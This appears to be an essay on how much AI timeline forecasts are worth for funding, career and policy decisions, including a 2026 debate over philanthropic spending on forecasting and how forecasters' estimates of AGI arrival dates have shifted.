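Cook's funder asks which of two AGI timelines is right. Someone who learns that it is B still has to plan for an arrival date that could easily be 2030 or 2060.

An accurate warning shortly before AGI arrives could be worth several times as much as knowing years ahead which broad timeline is right. Cook and Corlouer modelled a "fire alarm", when the funder learns exactly how long is left. An alarm six months ahead, with time to spend 10% of the remaining money, raises utility by 36% compared with having no alarm. An alarm a year ahead, with time to spend 20%, raises it by 56%. Part of that gain depends on the funder finding something useful to buy in a few months, which could be difficult.

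The model also has only one funder. If other funders spend too little, as Cook thought they did, a funder who becomes convinced that AGI will arrive early finds better opportunities than the model allows for, so the forecast is worth more. The schedule matters less if academics and governments solve the problem on their own. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it ignores outside research, especially for people who expect AGI to take a long time.

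People who do the forecasting themselves also spend working time on it. Cook sketches this loss with a toy model in an appendix, and warns readers to take it with "a massive grain of salt". If a team expects to have eight years left, six months spent studying timelines uses up about 6% of that time, which is the most that a definite answer would be worth at even odds in the model of capacity.

Finally, the ceiling covers only the decision about how fast to spend. People use timelines to choose careers too.

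### Weighting dates by leverage

tlevin's student, choosing between starting work in 2027 and a master's degree that adds 40% to their yearly impact until 2036, gets a different answer depending on how they use the forecast. The options tie on a median date. If the student spreads the probability over many dates, the degree barely wins. If they use the share of important decisions about AI in each period instead, it wins more clearly, because many of the decisions will come after the technical milestones. Weighting each period by leverage then reverses the result.

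| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting by leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The student would miss the first period, which now carries the most weight, so the degree would have to double their yearly impact to make up for it. tlevin took the leverage figures from an internal survey in 2024 whose question was slightly different.

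The example also shows what better timelines would be worth to the student. Suppose that all the important decisions will fall in a single period, with the probabilities in the second column. Without more information, the student skips the degree and expects 3 × 15 + 45 + 40/3, or about 103. If they knew the period, they would skip the degree for an early date and take it for a date between 2029 and 2036, which raises the expectation to 45 + 1.4 × 45 + 13, or about 121. Knowing the period would be worth up to 17%, more than the ceiling for Cook's funder. However, the important decisions will probably be spread over several periods, and then no forecast could help the student this much.

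Uncertainty about leverage matters little in this example. If the student thought leverage before 2029 was equally likely to be 1 or 3, they should still skip the degree, and finding out which was right would raise their expected impact up to 2036 by only about 2%.

### Is early work really worth more?

tlevin's figure of 3 for early work leaves out how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Forethought argues that this matters too, because preventing a takeover is worth less if a small group seizes power afterwards or a war destroys much of civilization.

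Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of avoiding each of four failures: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and a society that fails to think through or reconcile its values. Multiplying the four chances gives a rough value for the future on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Date by which AI research is fully automated | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
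|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Forethought's 30–50% advantage for 2035 over 2027 comes from these estimates. Both researchers also rated 2035 higher than 2045, by 55% to 90%, mainly because a later date makes an authoritarian government more likely to lead. Their estimates differ by a factor of three to five, far more than either researcher's estimates differ between dates. The researchers also warn that they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day.

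The master's degree is still the worse choice after this correction. If success is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the later period, tlevin's leverage of 3 for early work falls to between 2 and 2.3, still well above the 1.2 at which the degree would break even.

The relative value of success under each timeline matters more to Cook's funder, who counts success as equally good under either one apart from the 2% discount. If success under B were worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as success under A, the funder would need a credence in A of about 62% to 66%, instead of 56%, to follow A's schedule. If it were worth a third less, as Mia's figure for 2045 implies, the threshold would fall to 46%. B's median of 2039 lies between Forethought's two later dates, so it is unclear which way to adjust. A funder with 55% credence in A could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on a value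 judgment that no forecast of AI capabilities can settle.

Forethought's advice therefore depends on the kind of work. Experienced people who can directly reduce the risk of a takeover should focus on early dates, but funders of that work should focus on dates closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should tentatively focus on later dates like 2045, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

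### Cook's two timelines in late 2026

In 2022, a median of 2027 was the aggressive option. In November 2026, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because of a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

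In that earlier update, the AI Futures Project had said it was somewhat more confident, partly because three forecasting methods gave similar dates. The size of the November revision suggests that its forecasts were less settled than they looked. Cook thinks this makes further work on timelines more valuable, since people whose credences change easily have more to gain from it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that the revisions go in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This is close to the advice to follow a mixed schedule.

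| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |

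Part of the gap arises because the milestones are defined differently. The experts' tendency to underestimate AI progress also shows in this survey. Their median forecast was that AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

The Metaculus forecast that Cook used for B has moved from 2039 to 2030, so its median is now about 4 years away, as close as A's was in 2022. A funder who repeated the exercise today with 2027 and 2030 would be comparing medians three years apart instead of twelve. Either would justify fast spending, so knowing which was right would probably be worth less than Cook's utilities imply. A funder who takes the experts' 2050 seriously faces a much wider gap, and the ceiling could be above 11%. But a funder would reach the ceiling only if evenly split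 between the two forecasts. On Cook's utilities, a funder who is 90% sure of either would gain only about 2%.

The probabilities forecasters publish also differ from the ones a funder needs. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while p(t) in the utility formula is the probability that AGI actually arrives at a given time. A funder who fully accepts the 2027 forecast but sees a 50% chance of a long international pause puts only 50% on AGI arriving early. On Cook's figures, that is below the 56% threshold, so B's schedule is better. For this funder, a forecast of whether governments will agree to a pause could be worth more than another forecast of AI capabilities.

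By the end of 2027, everyone will know for free whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived, so a forecast bought now is worth only what the funder gains by acting on it before then. If the 2027 forecast is right, that gain could be most of the value, because money spent later would do little good. If it is wrong, the main loss is a year of spending too fast.

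## Who pays for AI forecasts and what they use them for

The ceiling calculated for Cook's funder assumes that the funder spends according to the forecast. Real AI forecasts have a more mixed audience. Most are free to read because philanthropists cover the cost, so readers don't have to show what a forecast is worth to them by paying for it. In 2026, people arguing over whether philanthropists should keep paying gave some figures and made many claims about who uses forecasts and for what.

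### How much donors spend

Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, estimated that donors in effective altruism had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The estimate covers forecasts on every subject and includes funding for the prediction market Manifold, Metaculus and a programming language for making estimates. Abramovitch wrote that the Forecasting Research Institute alone received tens of millions of dollars.

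His total is a rough one, taken from the grant spreadsheets of Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. He had listed the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for clients, among the groups that received millions. A staff member there replied that it had not received millions and that most of its income came from clients.

Others in the discussion gave annual figures. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, and at that rate it would take more than six years to spend $100 million. One participant estimated that perhaps $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future goes to forecasting, and thought that even this figure must include projects such as *AI 2027* and METR. So donors probably spend around $10 million a year on AI forecasting, and much less if evaluations of existing models don't count.

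Abramovitch also guesses that people in the movement have spent thousands of person-years on forecasting. If a person-year costs $100,000, a thousand of them cost $100 million, as much as all the grants. But many of those hours were probably free time that people would otherwise have spent on other games.

Far more money passes through commercial prediction markets, where Abramovitch estimates trading at about $500 billion a year. This figure is a poor measure of the demand for forecasts because it counts the money that bettors stake against each other. Many of the bets are on basketball players or the price of bitcoin five minutes from now.

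Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Abramovitch was glad the fund closed but expected Coefficient Giving to keep giving at least $5 million a year to forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

The change may still affect which forecasts get money. One participant pointed out that forecasting grants will now presumably have to meet the same criteria as the other grants in their fund. A grantmaker choosing between a survey of AI timelines and a safety laboratory has to ask what the survey would change. In a fund devoted to forecasting, grantmakers can more easily count a more accurate forecast as a success in itself.

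The fund's staff were aware of this problem. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting, which closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for forecasts that would guide action. Its counterexample was a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which has no clear policy implications for most people. The foundation planned to give $8–10 million, then said it would fund fewer projects because the fund was winding down. Evidence that high-stakes decision-makers wanted a project could strengthen an application but was not required.

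### The case that forecasting is a pastime

Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars on another market, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He thinks donors started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve. He thinks so much spending should have produced results as visible as hens freed from cages or the roughly 200,000 lives that the Against Malaria Foundation has saved, but he sees little sign that forecasts have led to demonstrably better decisions. If forecasts were that useful, he argues, donors would be paying teams to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and tools.

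His explanation is that forecasting has become part of the culture of effective altruism, like living in group houses, and that people enjoy it. They like being right when others are wrong, and feeling that they have improved the world's understanding when they move a market on some AI question from 57% to 53%. He has no objection to forecasting as a hobby (the consumption defence), but doesn't want charitable money to pay for it.

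The lack of visible results is weaker evidence against forecasting than it seems, because a forecast does good only through someone's decision, and whoever acted usually gets the credit. One participant suggested that Open Philanthropy's research into how hard it would be to produce meat from cultured cells may have moved millions of dollars to better uses, such as campaigns for cage-free eggs. If so, a forecast contributed to one of the successes that Abramovitch contrasts with forecasting. Another participant doubted that the research had moved opinion in the right direction.

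Abramovitch's cultural explanation is also hard to test against the alternatives. People can enjoy something useful, and donors might fund platforms because nobody else will pay for a public good. But the explanation fits forecasting platforms better than it fits most consulting reports, because the platforms attract people who forecast for fun and choose questions that are fun to forecast.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute counts as impact

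Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied to Abramovitch that he shared many of the concerns but was more positive about what forecasting had achieved. He gave a long list of examples, some much easier for an outsider to check than others.

| Type of evidence | Rosenberg's examples | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A decision changed | A forecasting tournament partly inspired a call for proposals on AI benchmarks | The call cites the tournament |
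| Citations | The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND reports, *The Economist*, the *New York Times* | That the citations exist, but not what they changed |
| Confidential work | AI companies' safety policies, senior US national security officials, UK and US agencies | Almost nothing |

The best example is the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, or standard tests, within a few years. The forecasts also showed that disagreements about AI's effects on the world did not come from different expectations about those tests. Both findings were reasons to pay for better benchmarks, and the institute heard that they had played a role when Coefficient Giving launched its call for new ones. A different forecast could plausibly have led to a different choice, because the call would have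 been less urgent if forecasters had expected the old benchmarks to last for decades.

The tournament only partly inspired the call, and the foundation might have made it anyway, since many researchers could see that scores were rising fast. The forecast was also of test scores over a few years, so this example is not evidence that estimates of when AGI will arrive change grants.

Citations show that writers thought a forecast worth mentioning, but some may only have wanted support for a view they already held. Rosenberg argues that the institute resembles research groups such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help a donor tell whether a source is useful to many people or just quoted often.

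The confidential cases could include the most valuable work, since an AI company would rarely announce that a forecast had made it delay a model. They could also include briefings that officials listened to and then forgot. Rosenberg says the institute has shared the details with its funders, who can judge them, but other potential donors have to take them on trust.

Even a proven influence on decisions may do harm. When a Swift Centre staff member wrote that the centre had helped leading AI companies make decisions, Abramovitch replied that this was probably harmful on balance. He weakly believes that working with most of these companies speeds up dangerous development.

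Rosenberg also makes a simpler argument from scale. Governments and philanthropists spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so spending a tiny fraction of that on knowing more seems reasonable. If forecasting costs $10 million a year and informs $2 billion of spending, it pays for itself by making that spending half a percent more effective. But forecasts can do this only if they change where some of the $2 billion goes. Rosenberg says their impact so far has been far from what he had hoped for, and that he is uncertain whether it will be enough in future.

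### Clients who want forecasts and don't use them

Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects predictions of research results, thinks Abramovitch's case against forecasting is far too strong, but she also thinks most organizations interested in forecasts will do nothing substantive with them. For the rest, she suggested estimating the benefit from the share of spending that forecasts inform and how much they change that spending. An organization might spend $1 billion a year and consult forecasts for 2% of it. If the forecasts made that $20 million 5% more effective, they would be worth $1 million a year.

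Vivalt's use of forecasts passes this test. Before she runs an experiment, she uses predictions of its result to help decide how many people to recruit. A simple two-group experiment needs about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 3,100 to detect an effect half that size. Because she can choose any number of participants, even a modest change in the forecast changes the best choice, which is not true of the decision to build a plant.

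In the same debate, the founder of two companies that have run forecasting projects for more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks said more bluntly that no client had cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. Clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or managers did not use the forecasts. The founder said managers had ignored accurate predictions about product demand, launch dates and budget overruns when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. Someone who sells forecasts has a reason to blame the clients, but the account fits what Alan Meyer saw in hospitals, where forecasts came after decisions.

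It also suggests that donors may be paying to solve the wrong problem, because greater accuracy will not help if managers ignore accurate forecasts. The founder would rather see research on the rare organizations that use forecasts, and on ways to get leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision.

A staff member at Founders Pledge, which has made many forecasting grants, defends forecasting mainly for the process it puts people through. Speaking personally, the staff member doubted that any important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. But in interviews about a grant for a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone treated accurate forecasts as a side effect. They valued the process because it made people choose useful questions, break their reasoning into steps and find exactly where they disagreed.

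This may be right, and it would explain why people who have made forecasts often value forecasting more than people who only read the results. But if the process produces the benefit, a donor should compare forecasting with cheaper ways to make a team reason carefully, such as asking a colleague to argue the other side. The donor would also have little reason to pay top forecasters when a think tank's own staff could make the forecasts, even if less accurately.

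The price of AI forecasts may soon matter less. Rosenberg expects AI systems to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and to let policy researchers ask exactly the question they care about. He thinks conditional forecasts, such as how much a safeguard would reduce cyberattacks, are often the most helpful to decision-makers, and Coefficient Giving made a similar point in its call for proposals. A forecast that costs almost nothing is worth having even if it rarely changes a decision, as long as people can read it quickly and ignore it when it doesn't matter.

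### Forecasts meant to move someone else

Some people who make or commission AI forecasts already know what they want to do and hope to change other people's minds. Miles Brundage argued in 2022 that most AI policy work is the same whenever advanced AI arrives. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), he still thought the date mattered little to many policies, but he had come to value forecasts because "most policymakers won't act unless they perceive the situation as urgent". He compared this to the many warnings about pandemics before COVID.

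Suppose a legislator values a law at 100 if advanced AI arrives during the current term and at 0 otherwise, and supporting it takes political effort equivalent to 30 on the same scale. The legislator should support the law only if the chance of early arrival is above 30%, and currently estimates it at 20%. An honest study that is equally likely to raise this estimate to 35% or lower it to 5% is worth 0.5 × (35 − 30) = 2.5 to the legislator. An advocate who wants the law regardless of when advanced AI arrives would recommend it whatever the study found, but the study gives the advocate an even chance of winning the legislator's vote.

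Like the plant manager, the advocate would prefer a compliant forecaster, and a legislator who knows this will stay at 20%. So persuading people with a forecast depends on their believing that the forecaster could have reached the opposite result. Brundage left OpenAI partly for this reason, because people often dismiss talk of urgency as hype when it comes from a company that sells AI. He thought public information already justified urgency, so he mostly wanted to add a credible messenger and a clearer case.

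Two months later, Brundage put this into practice in *Time's Up for AI Policy*. He wrote that AI would almost certainly be better than people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years, and called for comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025. He admitted that he had no airtight argument. The deadline passed without such a law, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes US policy as having moved to a growth-first, unregulated approach. One failed appeal doesn't show that forecasts never persuade, and Brundage had already warned that policy might stay slow even if forecasting became very rigorous.

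Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has made some of the boldest forecasts in the industry, gave a similar account in June 2026. Before AI's radical effects were visible, he found it hard to convince most policymakers that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. He added that even if policymakers had been willing to act, good policies would have been hard to design because nobody knew exactly what form the effects would take. Knowing more precisely when the effects would arrive would not have solved that problem.

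*AI 2027* reached a larger audience than most forecasts, and one participant in the dispute believed the US vice president had read it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that they aimed for accuracy and hoped to start a broad conversation, and that the scenario is not a recommendation. Readers had apparently taken the year in the title as a firm prediction, and in November 2025 the forecasters added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A scenario with a date is easier to remember than a probability distribution, but it may give readers the wrong idea of what the forecasters believe.

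In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), Leicht, who values prediction highly, argues against relying on persuasion. He says works like *AI 2027* have succeeded mainly as communication to interested outsiders, with mixed effects at best, and have done little to improve the strategy of the policy groups closest to the forecasters. In his view, few people turn forecasts into plans for when to push which policy.

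His examples are the defeats that followed the advocacy of 2023. Safety groups did not anticipate that growing commercial use would weaken political support, or that aligning themselves with one party would put their gains at risk when the other took power. They also underestimated how quickly limits based on computing power would become imprecise, which he thinks contributed to the veto of a California AI bill, SB 1047. He is explaining the defeats after the fact, and better planning might not have prevented them. His explanations also mostly concern politics, which forecasts of AI capabilities do not cover.

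Leicht wants each organization to bet on one narrow prediction. An organization that expects job losses to be the first major shock should build ties with unions and write labour policy now, because it will not have the credibility to do so afterwards. Suppose a group that prepares for one kind of shock is worth 10 if that shock comes first and 1 if another does, while a group that partly prepares for every kind is worth 4 whichever comes first. Preparing for one kind is better if that shock has more than a one in three chance of coming first.

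If one of two shocks is sure to come first, two groups that each specialize in a different shock are worth 11 together, compared with 8 for two generalists. The specialists are worth 11 whichever shock comes first, so they need an agreement to split the work more than they need an accurate forecast. Leicht relies on similar reasoning when he accepts that a wrong bet could destroy an organization but expects the organizations together to cover the possibilities. A forecast would still help a funder decide how many specialists to support in each area.

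Brundage therefore values forecasts mainly for legislators, who might act sooner because of them, while Leicht values them mainly for advocates, who may have to choose different allies. Leicht can cite work linking AI with national security as a partial success, but neither has shown that a forecast of when AGI will arrive produced a law.

### Signs that a forecast serves a decision

Funders who want to know whether a forecast is for a decision can look for four signs, none of which is conclusive.

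| Sign | Why it suggests decision use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone named the options and the threshold beforehand | Some possible result would change the choice | People may ignore the threshold when the time comes |
| The decision-maker chose the question | Forecasters tend to choose questions they can settle neatly | A manager may choose a question with a safe answer |
| A record exists of a plan that changed | The forecast had an effect | A useful forecast often confirms the plan, and a useless one can change it |
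| The client would publish an unwelcome result | The client does not want it only for persuasion or protection | Companies and governments can have good reasons for secrecy |

An organization's record of changed plans is more informative after many forecasts. A firm that faced the plant decision repeatedly and bought the 90% forecast each time would get a prediction of low demand, and cancel, about 34% of the time. The chance that ten such forecasts in a row would all leave the plan unchanged is under 2%. If an organization has commissioned ten AI forecasts and never altered a plan, either its choices were far from the point where a forecast would change them or it is using the forecasts for something other than making those choices.

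Among funders, Coefficient Giving's benchmark call is, at least partly, a recorded case of a forecast changing a decision. The foundation's grantmakers also predict the outcomes of their own grants and check those predictions later, which lets them correct their judgment on the questions they decide. Neither its public notices nor Rosenberg's examples give an AI timeline at which the foundation would spend faster or slower. The large gains calculated for Cook's funder would come from adjusting its spending to timelines in this way.

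AI companies come closest to naming a threshold. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, an essay on useful questions for forecasters, quotes a version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promised to respond if a model had reached "critical" risk or if it forecast that one would, so a forecast alone could trigger the response. The promised response was to "focus our efforts" on safety and to continue some development only if OpenAI could reasonably assure itself that doing so was safe. Anthropic promised security that would make theft of its models by non-state attackers "unlikely", without giving a probability. With thresholds this vague, a company could respond to almost any forecast in almost any way.

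The same essay suggests four questions of its own, such as whether a leading company will break a safety commitment or whether US law will require outside tests before a model's release. The events are important, but someone looking for good questions chose them, and nobody has said what they would do after each answer. METR (2025) did better on this point, since it wanted the answers itself and worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on the wording. One question was about a tripling of the pace of AI progress. For wider upheaval, they used substitutes that everyone could recognize, such as unprecedented changes in the world's energy use. These substitutes make the forecast easy to score, but a government deciding how to prepare would care about the upheaval itself.

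One participant in the dispute noted that AI companies also pay the institute for forecasts to help with safety planning, and saw this as a sign that the forecasts are useful, because companies have a reason to spend well. The argument is sound, but a company that expects regulation also has a reason to commission outside forecasts for symbolic use, so the payments alone don't show which reason applies.

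Governments have commissioned studies of the future of AI. In the main British example of 2026, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology department on five scenarios, published in June. In one, progress slows and causes little disruption, and in another, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and escapes proper control. The office gives no probabilities, saying that the scenarios are not predictions and that their likelihood is outside the scope of the work. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the workshop behind Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

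Scenarios without probabilities can still help with a decision. A policy team can work out its best option in each of the five scenarios. If the same option is best in all of them, the team can choose it now, and a forecast of which scenario will come true would be nearly worthless. If the best option differs, the team knows it needs probabilities, and for which scenarios. This check is rough, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, but it costs much less than a forecast.

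It is unclear how many teams do this. The office says its earlier scenarios are in regular demand and that departments have used them widely to test policies, but a symbolic document would be in demand too. The office doesn't name any policy that a department changed as a result. The earlier scenarios also took from 2023 to April 2025 to publish, so a department waiting for them would have missed two years of rapid progress.

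Individuals may use AI timelines more than any institution does. Rosenberg says timelines play a huge role in career decisions, and choices between a degree and a job, or a book and a shorter project, depend on when advanced AI arrives. Elmore thinks some people who changed course would have done better not to, but nobody has published a count of how many changed course or how many of them were worse off for it. A survey could first ask people what forecast would change their plans, then show them a new one.

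The supply of timelines doesn't depend on these choices. Lifland and colleagues plan to update theirs regularly as evidence comes in. One organizer of yearly AI forecasting surveys spent about 18 hours on the 2026 edition and thought it barely worth the time. The organizer ran the surveys to show how fast AI is progressing compared with expectations and which forecasters to trust, and said the predictions were not meant for direct use in important decisions.

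Readers who have chosen a threshold for changing their decision can check each new update in a few minutes. For example, tlevin's student could decide to take the master's degree only if less than about 7% of the important decisions seem likely to be made before 2029. Without a threshold, readers have no obvious point at which to stop reading.
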